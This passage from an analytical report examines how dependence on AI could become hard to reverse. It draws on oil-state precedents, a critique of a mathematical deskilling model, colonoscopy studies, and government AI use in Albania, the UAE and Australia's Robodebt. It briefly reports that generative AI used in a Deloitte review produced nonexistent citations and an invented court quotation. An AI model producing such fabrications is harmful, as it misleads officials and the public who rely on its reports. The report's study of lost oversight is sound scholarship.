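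How oil protects autocrats is also in dispute. In *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (2015), Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes compared each country with itself over time and found that oil helped dictatorships survive mainly by protecting them from rival dictators, not from democrats. Oil income also went with higher military spending. These findings give taxation a smaller role, because they suggest that the government is buying off generals who might stage a coup, and that ordinary citizens may not have had much influence to lose.

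Experiments on the tax mechanism have also had conflicting results. In Indonesia, Laura Paler found that people were more willing to monitor their local government when she encouraged them to think of its money as coming from their taxes than when they thought of it as a windfall. In Ghana and Uganda, Brandon de la Cuesta and colleagues found that people demanded about as much accountability for oil money and foreign aid as for taxes, perhaps because citizens object to officials stealing from them wherever the money came from.

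The studies provide reasonable evidence that oil has helped existing autocracies last since the 1970s, but much less evidence that it turns established democracies into autocracies. Norway found large amounts of oil in 1969 and is still one of the most democratic countries in the world. Mexico, Indonesia and Nigeria all moved towards democracy around the end of the twentieth century while still producing plenty of oil, so oil does not keep autocracies in place permanently.

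### From oil revenue to AI revenue

Norway should encourage people in rich democracies, whose governments may be among the first to receive large revenues from AI. These countries already have courts, parties and a free press, and they could put the money in a public fund as Norway did. But Norway still taxes its citizens, and its government still needs nurses, teachers and soldiers. It shows that a democracy can cope with a large new source of income, but it doesn't show that one could cope if its people's work had also lost most of its value.

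Andersen and Ross's finding raises a different problem, which is that many governments might never receive the money from AI. A government can nationalise an oil field because the field can't move, but an AI company can serve customers in a hundred countries from data centres in three. If a country's workers lost their jobs to a foreign company's AI, its government would lose their taxes without gaining the company's. Such a state would be poor and dependent, and it might answer to the company, or to the company's government, more than to its own voters.

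Oil prices also fall from time to time, and a government that runs short may have to ask its citizens for taxes and offer them something in return. AI revenue might be steadier, in which case even the strongest results from oil states could understate the danger. But those results could equally overstate it, since some of the worst oil states had weak institutions long before they produced oil.

### What the precedents have in common

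| Precedent | How long the change took | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | Thousands of years | Possible early on, or after a fall in population |
| Industrialisation | About sixty years before wages caught up in Britain | Riots may have delayed machines locally |
| Southern US railway gauge | In use for about fifty years | Two days, after several months of preparation |
| Oil states | About a decade for governments to capture the profits | Some became more democratic while still producing oil |

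The handover in *AI 2027* finishes within three years. None of these changes did, so they are better evidence about gradual transitions than about sudden ones. But the speed of a change was a poor guide to how easily people could undo it. Farming spread over millennia and became almost impossible to give up, while the southern railways abandoned a fifty-year-old standard within two days. Reversal depended more on whether a workable alternative still existed and whether the people who wanted it could act together.

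People also remained necessary in all four cases. Early farmers needed their children's work. English landowners who bought threshing machines still needed labourers to bring in the harvest, and they needed soldiers when those labourers rioted. The railways changed gauge in two days because they had tens of thousands of men who knew how to move a rail.

Even oil states have needed people more than one would expect from their budgets. In late 1978 Iranian oil workers went on strike and cut the country's output by more than half. The following February the army declared itself neutral, and the Shah's government fell. Mahdavy had used Iran to define a rentier state, yet its ruler still could not do without oil workers and soldiers. A government whose wells and weapons ran on AI could have survived both the strike and the army's refusal to fight, and there is no historical precedent for how citizens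 would remove such a government.

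## A mathematical model of skill loss and irreversible dependence

People can take work back from AI only if they still know how to do it. Deskilling, the loss of ability that comes from no longer practising a task, could therefore make dependence on AI hard to reverse even if everyone wanted to. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models this process mathematically and concludes that a small improvement in AI could make human ability collapse, and that a society might then need centuries to recover. The model's equations support the conclusion about collapse only for some starting points, and they don't support the one about recovery time.

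### The two equations

The model tracks two quantities, each between 0 and 1. *H* is human skill, as a fraction of full competence, and *D* is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. AI capability, *K*, is on the same scale as *H* and stays fixed.

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + *δD*²(1 − *D*)

In the first equation, skill grows through learning and shrinks through forgetting. People learn at a rate *α*, but only from the tasks they still do, which is why the learning term includes 1 − *D*. They learn faster if they already have some skill to build on, as algebra helps with calculus, and more slowly as they approach mastery. The small number *ε* lets someone with no skill start learning. People forget at a rate *β*, in proportion to how much they know and how much they delegate.

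In the second equation, people delegate more when AI is better than they are (*K* is greater than *H*) and when others already delegate. The constants *γ* and *δ* set the strength of these two influences. A better AI makes people delegate faster, so they practise less and their skill falls. This widens the gap between them and the AI, which gives them a further reason to delegate.

### One path on each side of the threshold

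The baseline values are *α* = 0.05, *β* = 0.03, *γ* = *δ* = 0.5 and *ε* = 0.01. Suppose people start with 80% of full skill and delegate 10% of their tasks, as they do on average in Park and colleagues' simulations.

If *K* is 0.7, people are already better than the AI and gradually stop using it. After 50 time steps, their skill is about 96% and they delegate fewer than 1% of tasks.

If *K* is 0.9, skill at first rises slightly, to 82%, because people still do most of the work. But delegation reaches about 90% by step 20. Skill is still 72% then, so a test would give little cause for alarm. Skill then falls to about 30% by step 50 and 7% by step 100.

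The two paths differ because each value of *K* has a tipping point, where learning offsets forgetting and delegation is steady. With the baseline values, delegation is steady when *D* = *H* − *K*. Combining this with the first equation puts the tipping point at about 87% skill and 17% delegation when *K* is 0.7, and at 96% skill and 6% delegation when *K* is 0.9. A society with more skill and less delegation than this goes back to doing everything itself, while one with less skill and more delegation becomes completely dependent. As AI improves, the tipping point moves towards perfect skill and no delegation, so a society that was recovering can start moving towards dependence even if its skill and delegation were the same when the AI improved. Once *K* reaches 1, no combination of skill and delegation is safely above the tipping point.

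From the starting point used here, the outcome switches at a *K* of about 0.75. Park and colleagues put the threshold, *K**, at about 0.85. They simulated 100 people with some random variation and defined *K** as the value at which skill falls most steeply. Average skill at the end stayed above 0.80 while *K* was below 0.80, but was 0.594 at a *K* of 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. At the steepest point, an improvement of 0.01 in AI lowered skill by 12 percentage points.

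The two thresholds probably differ partly because the simulations include the "scope" of AI, meaning the share of tasks it can do at all, and the printed equations do not. Changing the other settings moved *K** between about 0.82 and 0.92. The starting point matters even more. At a *K* of 0.9, people who begin with 95% skill and delegate only 2% of tasks keep their skill, while the people in the earlier example lost almost all of theirs.

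It is therefore hard to say whether real AI has crossed the threshold. Park and colleagues estimate *K* by dividing AI's scores on four tests, including the American bar and medical licensing exams, by those of human experts. By this measure, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 two years later. They accept that exam scores may overstate competence at work.

### Recovery after the AI is gone

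Suppose someone withdraws the AI from the society with a *K* of 0.9 and people do everything themselves again.

| AI withdrawn after | Skill left | Steps needed to regain 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 72% | 9 |
| 50 steps | 30% | 44 |
| 100 steps | 7% | 77 |
| 200 steps | 0.3% | 113 |

In the society with a *K* of 0.7, people have nothing to recover. In the other, they recover slowly at first because they have little skill to build on. With 7% of full skill, they gain about 0.4 percentage points per step, compared with 1.3 when they have half.

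Recovery is slow, but the loss of skill isn't close to irreversible, since recovery after 100 steps of AI takes less time than the decline did. Park and colleagues estimate that going from no skill to 50% would take about 2,000 steps, apparently assuming that learning stays as slow as it is at the start. Their equation gives about 92 steps, because learning speeds up as skill returns. A sensitivity test in the same paper reports a recovery time of 77.8.

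They also write that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries to recover. The baseline time step has no fixed length, but the claim is wrong whether a step is a year or a month. With yearly steps, ten years of complete delegation would reduce skill from 80% to 59%, and people would need about 20 years to regain it. With monthly steps, they would have only 2% left but could recover in about eight years.

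Recovery does face a serious obstacle in the model, because nobody would choose to begin it. Delegation falls only when *H* is greater than *K* + *D*. Once people delegate nearly everything, this can't happen, because *H* can't exceed 1. Somebody would have to withdraw the AI and keep it away until people were back on the safe side of the tipping point. As with the railway gauges, the difficulty is getting everyone to act, and people who had lost their bargaining power might be unable to insist on it.

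### Practice without AI

Park and colleagues' main proposal is to make people do some tasks without AI. At a *K* of 0.9, requiring this for 20% of tasks raised final skill from 0.159 to 0.305. They therefore claim that the policy "preserves 92% more capability" than the baseline, in which AI already failed 5% of the time. Even with the policy, people end with less than a third of full competence, having started with about 80%. Requiring people to do 40% of tasks without AI raised final skill to 0.528.

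The first equation helps to explain these numbers. If people keep delegating a fixed share *D* of tasks, and we ignore the tiny *ε*, skill settles at

*H* = 1 − *βD*/(*α*(1 − *D*))

With the baseline values, skill settles above zero only if people delegate less than 62.5% of tasks. If AI can do 70% of tasks and people let it, their skill eventually disappears. Requiring people to do 20% of those tasks themselves reduces delegation to 56%, and the formula then predicts that skill settles at about 24%. Raising the requirement to 30% gives 42%, and raising it to 40% gives 57%. The simulations gave 31%, 42% and 53% for the same three cases, within about 7 percentage points of the formula.

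So the 20% figure can vary. People need less practice to keep a skill they forget slowly, and more practice if AI can do nearly all the work. A government would have to measure how fast its own staff forget.

Random AI failures have a similar effect. In simulations where AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, final skill was 0.346, compared with 0.127 when it never failed. Planned practice is safer, since a hospital can schedule it for a quiet morning and keep the AI ready as a backup. *AI as Teammate* (2026) compares three ways AI can harm medical trainees' development and considers deskilling the simplest to remedy in principle, by restoring lost practice. The American aviation regulator already recommends that pilots fly manually more often when their workload is low. A tax office could have its staff assess some returns without software every week, which would also show whether they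 still have the skill.

### What the model was fitted to

Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate separately for exam performance, colonoscopy, navigation and flying. For each, they took one reported decline and calculated the rate that would produce it. A decline of 21% over 12 weeks, for example, gives −ln(1 − 0.21)/12, or about 0.02 a week. Almost any model of forgetting could match a single number, so these fits can't show that this one is right.

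Some of the declines are also doubtful. In a simulator, 38% of pilots failed basic tests of awareness. Park and colleagues treat this as a 38% loss of skill over a career, assuming that nearly all the pilots could once have passed. The same body of research found that pilots had kept their manual control skills well.

In their largest test, they fitted the first equation to 102 mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international assessment of 15-year-olds. The scores came from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, and internet use stood in for delegation. The equation accounted for 94.6% of the variation with three parameters, and beat two more complicated models on a measure that penalises extra parameters. But it also needs a starting level of skill for each country, presumably the country's first score. If we count those 15 numbers as parameters too, the equation does worse than both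 models on that measure.

The fit also provides no evidence about *K**, because it takes delegation from the data and never uses the second equation. Nearly all of the scores predate chatbots, and newer results fit less well. If the time unit is a year and 90% of people are online, the fitted equation predicts a fall of about 4 points in the average OECD mathematics score over three years. The score fell by 9 points between 2022 and 2025, according to OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, while science scores did not change. Students presumably use the internet for both subjects. AI may have contributed, since OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* finds that 46% of students use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. But we can't separate AI's effect from those of the pandemic or changes in teaching using these averages.

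Park and colleagues say the evidence supports their rates of decay but not the threshold or the two stable outcomes, which follow from the form of the equations. In the equations, learning depends on existing skill, and people copy one another's delegation but cannot notice the danger and hold back.

The model also barely accounts for written knowledge. In some simulations, newcomers replace 2% of the population at each step and arrive with the average skill of everyone else. Real trainees can learn more than their colleagues know, from textbooks, recordings, foreign teachers or AI itself. Starting newcomers at 50% skill slowed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Raising *ε* from 0.01 to 0.25, a crude way to represent better training, cut the recovery time from 77.8 steps to 28. Books would probably help less with surgery than with tax law, because much of a surgeon's skill comes from practice.

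People might also use the time they save to learn something else. Park and colleagues tested this with two skills and found that total ability could rise slightly, but only while AI was good at just one of them.

### What happened to doctors' skills

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had introduced AI to spot polyps. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 that the same doctors did without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

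The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and other conditions also changed while it ran. Poland suspended its screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, less often than they had without it a few months earlier. This suggests that the patients or the workload had changed, although the fall in detection in colonoscopies done without AI remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* finds difficult to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

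The doctors had also done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and during the second period they still did almost half without AI. It would be surprising if they had forgotten how within three months. They may have paid less attention once they were used to having help, as Budzyń and colleagues suggest. If so, the loss could be much easier to reverse than the model implies.

A later Norwegian trial supports the same conclusion. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they had AI and 27.2% after they lost it. The margin of error allows for a fall to about 23%, so the trial can't rule out some deskilling, but a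 relative drop as large as the Polish one looks unlikely. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. When adjusted for differences between patients, their final rate was about the same as their first.

This trial also has weaknesses. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so the less experienced ones could have improved through ordinary practice, which would hide a loss of skill. Three doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the AI had been removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Both results could therefore be right if deskilling fades soon after people stop relying on AI.

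### Students and puzzle solvers

Experiments on learning show clearer harm, but often of a different kind. In the education study that Park and colleagues used, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 17% worse than others on a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers removed the loss. These students had mostly failed to learn something new, whereas in the model they count as having forgotten something they knew.

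In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had used AI for fraction problems solved fewer and skipped more once they lost access to it. The first experiment may have exaggerated the effect, because AI could have helped people who couldn't do fractions pass the entry test, so the researchers ran a second experiment to address this. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't. But participants chose whether to ask, so the difference may be because weaker players asked more often.

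By contrast, a randomised experiment in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no evidence that using AI for a task harmed people's performance on follow-up questions without it, and less educated participants did modestly better. Participants answered these questions straight after the task, so the experiment couldn't measure the effects of years of delegation.

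None of these studies followed people long enough to test for a threshold. A better test would vary how much people delegate to AI for several years, then withdraw the AI and measure how quickly their skills recover. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people through three waves, in which routine use of AI rose from 19.0% to 65.2%. But its argument that their skills eroded relies partly on how confident they felt, and confidence can change when skill does not.

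### Small risks in a million decisions

Delegation could also lead to an irreversible loss if everyone kept their skills. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, point out that a very small risk per decision adds up when AI makes a great many decisions. If each has a probability *p* of causing an irreversible loss, the chance that one decision is harmless is 1 − *p*. The chance that *N* independent decisions are all harmless is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one loss is

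1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p* is one in a million and AI makes a million decisions, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. It is about 10% for 100,000 decisions and more than 99.99% for ten million. An agency could therefore go from fairly safe to almost certain disaster just by using the same software more. The formula applies equally to people, so AI adds to the risk only if it makes more decisions than they would have made or gets more of them badly wrong.

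Independence is a strong assumption because a single fault can affect every copy of a model, as with the ten essential services that all ran on one model. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) warns that organisations in critical sectors may buy the same systems. Suppose a software update has a 1% chance of containing a fault that makes one decision in 10,000 go irreversibly wrong, and that no decision goes irreversibly wrong without the fault. The average risk per decision is still one in a million, but the chance of any loss in a million decisions is now only about 1%. If the fault is there, it will cause about 100 losses.

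The formula can therefore greatly overstate the chance of a loss, and it does not show how many losses might happen at once. If society can survive one loss but not a hundred together, the shared fault is the greater danger, even though it is much less likely to cause any loss.

Human reviewers can reduce *p*, but they reduce it less if they lose their skill. If one decision in a million would cause an irreversible loss and reviewers catch 90% of those errors, the chance of a loss in a million independent decisions falls from 63% to about 10%. If deskilled reviewers catch only 30%, the chance rises to about 50%, even though the AI is no worse than before.

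## Governments that have handed decisions to machines: Albania, the United Arab Emirates and Australia

Skilled reviewers can correct an AI system's errors only if their government lets them overrule it. Governments have divided power between people and machines in very different ways. In 2025 Albania named an AI system as a minister, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that AI would help draft its laws and advise its cabinet. In 2015 Australia began letting a much simpler program decide who owed the government money, and that program took over far more decisions than Albania's AI minister has so far.

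### Three scales instead of a ladder

Harari and Graylin both describe the transition as a series of stages. Engin's *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)* (2025) instead places each use of AI on three continuous scales: decision authority (who decides), process autonomy (how much the system does without human involvement) and accountability (who answers for the result). If a bank lets AI search for fraud without supervision but allows it to decide very little, that use has high process autonomy, while decision authority stays mostly with humans.

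A position on these scales describes a current arrangement and doesn't predict how it will change. Several social media platforms used AI for most of their moderation, then brought people back after the software wrongly flagged too many posts. Institutions can also skip steps, or use the same model for advice in one office and for decisions in another. Engin avoids stages partly because people who call greater autonomy "the next stage" may forget that somebody chose it.

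The scales have thresholds at which existing checks are no longer enough. A tax agency crosses one when its software makes more assessments than staff can check, so they have to audit a sample. Suppose the software gets one assessment in 1,000 wrong. An audit of 500 random cases would find no errors about 61% of the time, and the agency would need to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Another threshold separates systems that inform a decision from those that make it.

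Engin acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework over time or developed reliable measures for its three scales. Engin defines authority as a legitimate entitlement to decide, which is closer to formal authority than to effective control. A minister who signs every AI draft unread would therefore still be at the human end of the authority scale. Engin recognises that opaque analysis can influence people who keep the authority to decide, but anyone using the framework would still need to assess effective control separately.

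### Albania's virtual minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the Albanian government's website for public services. That September the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a member of his cabinet, with oversight of everything the government buys from companies. He promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, 2025).

Legally, Diella received much less. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), the president's decree approving the 16 cabinet members did not include Diella, but made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, so Diella can't vote in cabinet. It therefore seems to have received no legal powers of its own.

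Diella also did little in its first months as a minister. In October 2025 DW found no evidence that it made decisions, and an Albanian IT specialist called it "just a chatbot". The government had not disclosed Diella's training data, its code or who supervised it. Ten months later, the government still had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

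The start date for AI in Albania's public procurement is unclear. In October 2026, Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* quoted the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, as saying it would begin that autumn. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an announcement by the government's Media and Information Agency, gives her target as autumn of the year after the announcement. The announcement is undated, so the target may be 2026 or 2027.

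On 11 November, a procurement process run entirely by AI was still an aim, according to 24 ore's *Rama*. Six days later, Rama presented a new system for centralised purchasing. The virtual assistant Diella is to oversee the process (24 ore's *Modeli i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*), and a second assistant, Gjoni, will soon join it (24 ore's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*). AI "will analyse risk", according to Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026). None of these announcements shows that AI has yet awarded or blocked a contract.

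Risk analysis could still give the software a lot of control in practice. Suppose six companies bid to build a road and the software marks two as too risky. If officials never look at those two, they still choose the winner, but only from the other four. A company that used to bribe the officials might then bribe whoever sets the risk scores.

Albanian prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group, and have charged the agency's director and deputy director. IntelliNews reports that nobody has been indicted and that Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. The allegations still undermine the claim that software would remove the opportunity for corruption, because the people who configure the software could be corrupt.

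The opposition Democratic Party said it would take the president's decree on Diella to the Constitutional Court (Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional*). Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister* reports an appeal over who would be accountable for the AI's decisions. If Diella has no legal powers, the court has little to take away from it, even though the government calls it a minister.

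The second challenge comes from Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the avatar uses. She says she never agreed to this (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*). Bisha is suing Rama, the cabinet, the agency that developed Diella and others, and has asked the court to suspend Diella until it decides the case (Tirana Times, 2026). The government denies misusing her likeness. Neither challenge had removed Diella by November 2026, when Rama was giving it a role in the new purchasing system.

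### The Emirati plans for laws and cabinet meetings

The UAE has given AI a more modest title than Albania has, but its work could be more influential. In April 2025 the UAE cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office. The Financial Times reported that the government wanted AI to help write new laws and review and amend existing ones. The office would link federal and local laws to court rulings and data on public services, so software could track each law's effects and regularly suggest changes. The government expected this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster.

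In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. It would also advise the boards of federal agencies and state-owned companies. The system would analyse decisions immediately and give technical advice, while ministers continued to make the decisions.

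Faster lawmaking could help a government keep up with AI. An AI capability that grows 16-fold in the four years a legislature spends on a law would grow only about 2.3-fold if the law took 70% less time. Software that finds contradictions between two statutes saves time without weakening anyone's control. But if ministers just spend less time on each draft, they could end up approving laws they don't understand. The UAE's Federal National Council can discuss bills and recommend changes but cannot block them, so ministers have fewer outsiders to catch a bad clause than in a country with a stronger parliament.

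Putting the same adviser in the cabinet and on the boards also means that both can miss the same errors. Suppose an agency's board and the cabinet each catch 80% of serious errors in a proposal. If they work independently, only 4% get past both. If both rely entirely on the same system, and it misses the same errors each time, 20% get through, although ministers would think they had checked the proposal twice.

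It is hard to tell how much of this was in operation by late 2026. The cabinet role was due to have started by then, but cabinet discussions are private, so outsiders can't see how often ministers consult the system or change their minds because of it. Nor can they tell from a published law how much of the first draft came from AI. On Engin's scales, the announced role counts as informing decisions rather than making them. Outsiders would need a record of what the system advised and what ministers then did to know whether ministers were still deciding in practice.

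### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme shifted more power from officials to software than anything Albania or the UAE is known to have done, although it used simple automation rather than modern AI. The software compared two sets of records and did some division.

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office held figures for the whole year. When the records didn't match, an official would usually investigate, for example by asking the employer for payslips. The government tested an automated system, Robodebt, in 2015 and expanded it in 2016. Robodebt spread a person's annual earnings evenly over the period they had worked, often the full 26 fortnights of the year, and treated the average as what they had earned in each fortnight. If this implied that the government had overpaid, it demanded the money back unless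 the person could prove otherwise.

Suppose a benefit pays A$550 a fortnight and falls by 60 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other 13. She correctly reports no income while claiming, so she is entitled to 13 × A$550 = A$7,150.

Her earnings for the year are A$26,000, which a program averages over 26 fortnights to get A$1,000 in each. At that income, her benefit should have fallen by 0.6 × (1,000 − 100) = A$540, to A$10 a fortnight. The program calculates a debt of 13 × A$540 = A$7,020, when she owes nothing. The same method would give the right answer for somebody who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, but it went wrong for people with irregular work, who are among the people most likely to need welfare.

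Spotting this mistake took no advanced knowledge, but automation repeated it on a large scale. Officials had carried out about 20,000 of these checks a year, and the new system could start about 20,000 a week. Many of the people it contacted had to find payslips from years earlier. Some no longer had them, or had worked for companies that no longer existed.

### How Robodebt ended

By early 2017 recipients were already publicising false debts, and Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, had ruled that averages alone couldn't prove a debt. The government lost several such cases but did not appeal. The rulings were unpublished and didn't bind it in other people's cases, so it kept using the method.

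Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken to pay a supposed debt, challenged the debt in the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop relying on income averages alone. Later that month it conceded her case, and the court declared that the demand had no valid basis. In May 2020 the government promised refunds.

When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement in 2021, he said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of almost A$2,000 each. The settlement included A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

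After the scheme had stopped, a royal commission, an inquiry with the power to compel evidence, exposed how it had begun and why it had lasted. In its 2023 report, the commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The commission also heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

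Robodebt fits Engin's framework poorly in two ways. Engin associates simple, rule-based systems with transparent processes and outputs that people can check fully. Anybody could have checked Robodebt's arithmetic, but the department had cut most of the staff time needed to check it. Engin's accountability scale also runs from people to AI, but Robodebt mainly shifted the burden from officials to the citizens who had to disprove the debts. Danaher's idea of algocracy fits the scheme well because it doesn't require an advanced machine.

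| Case | Who decides | What the system does unaided | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diella, late 2026 | Officials | Answers questions from the public; its procurement role is still being introduced | The prime minister |
| Emirati plans | Ministers, with advice from AI | Analyses decisions and suggests changes to laws | Ministers |
| Robodebt, 2016–2019 | The program, unless the recipient disproved the debt | Matched records, calculated debts and started recovery, often without a caseworker | The government in law, but recipients had to correct the errors |

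### Officials who quietly use AI

AI can influence a government's decisions without the public knowing, because officials can consult a chatbot without announcing it. In March 2025 New Scientist used a freedom-of-information request to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. That August the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in a newspaper interview that he quite often used AI for a second opinion. Both men used AI as an oracle, and nothing suggests that it controlled their decisions.

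Many less senior officials also use AI. In a British government trial reported in June 2025, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot for three months. They estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, and 82% said they wouldn't want to go back to working without it. But a separate evaluation by the Department for Business and Trade found no good evidence that such savings had made the department more productive.

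The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that 11 federal agencies listed 282 uses of generative AI in 2024, up from 32 in 2023. Such inventories help outsiders see where agencies use AI, but they can miss cases where an official pastes a file into a chatbot.

Using AI to draft rules can influence policy more than asking it for podcast ideas. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations, and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. The plan resembles the Emirati one, but the public learned about it from reporters. People must still approve American regulations, and the law usually requires the department to invite public comments. These checks catch errors only if someone reads the draft closely.

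In 2025 Australia's employment department published a review by the consulting firm Deloitte of the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited works that didn't exist. It also included an invented quotation from the judgment in Amato's case against Robodebt. The department hadn't caught these errors before publication. Deloitte then disclosed that it had used generative AI and returned part of its A$440,000 fee. Rudge could catch the errors because false references are easy to check, but a plausible, one-sided summary of the evidence would have been much harder to detect.

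### Which would people notice sooner?

When a government announces that it is handing decisions to a machine, people notice almost at once. When Albania's government played a video of Diella in parliament in September 2025, opposition members banged on their desks and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. Lawyers and journalists knew whom to question because the government had named the system and made someone responsible for it.

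An announcement can also draw attention to the wrong thing. Artan Fuga, a member of Albania's Academy of Sciences, told DW that the opposition debated an avatar when it should have debated the government's programme. The rules for scoring a bidder's risk would matter far more than the avatar's speech, but they are duller, and the government could change them without going to parliament.

Quiet reliance may go unnoticed for years unless it produces an obvious error. Robodebt was only partly hidden. The government announced that it would recover more welfare debt, and people who received the letters saw the result, but few outsiders knew at first how the program calculated the debts. Even after they found out, stopping it took almost three years. Early notice gave people a chance to respond, but they also needed a court that the government could not ignore.

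### Which is easier to withdraw?

Diella would be easy to withdraw today because hardly anything depends on it. If Rama retired the avatar, officials would go on awarding contracts as before. Withdrawing it would become harder if Albania dismissed its procurement staff, as the tax office dismissed its assessors. The Emirati adviser is probably also easy to remove for now, as long as ministers and their staff can still analyse policy without it.

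Australia could stop averaging incomes by instructing its officials to stop. Officials had made about 20,000 checks a year by the old method, so they could not have used it to continue making 20,000 a week, but Australia had no good reason to keep up that pace when it produced so many false debts. A government would find it much harder to withdraw software that correctly paid benefits to a million people, because people would have to take over that work immediately.

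A whole administration would probably find it harder to give up chatbots than to repeal a law, even though an individual official could give one up more easily than a government could repeal a law. The 26 minutes saved in the British trial was about 6% of a working day. If a department of 1,000 people used that saving to cut 60 jobs, it would have to recruit 60 people or do less work when it withdrew the software. The shortfall could be larger if the remaining staff had lost skills. Some officials would probably also keep using chatbots on their own phones, so cancelling the department's licences would not end its reliance on AI.

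A government that has announced it is handing decisions to AI at least has a contract to cancel or a decree to revoke. If thousands of officials have each started to rely on AI without recording it, ministers who wanted to end the practice would first have to find out which decisions AI had influenced.
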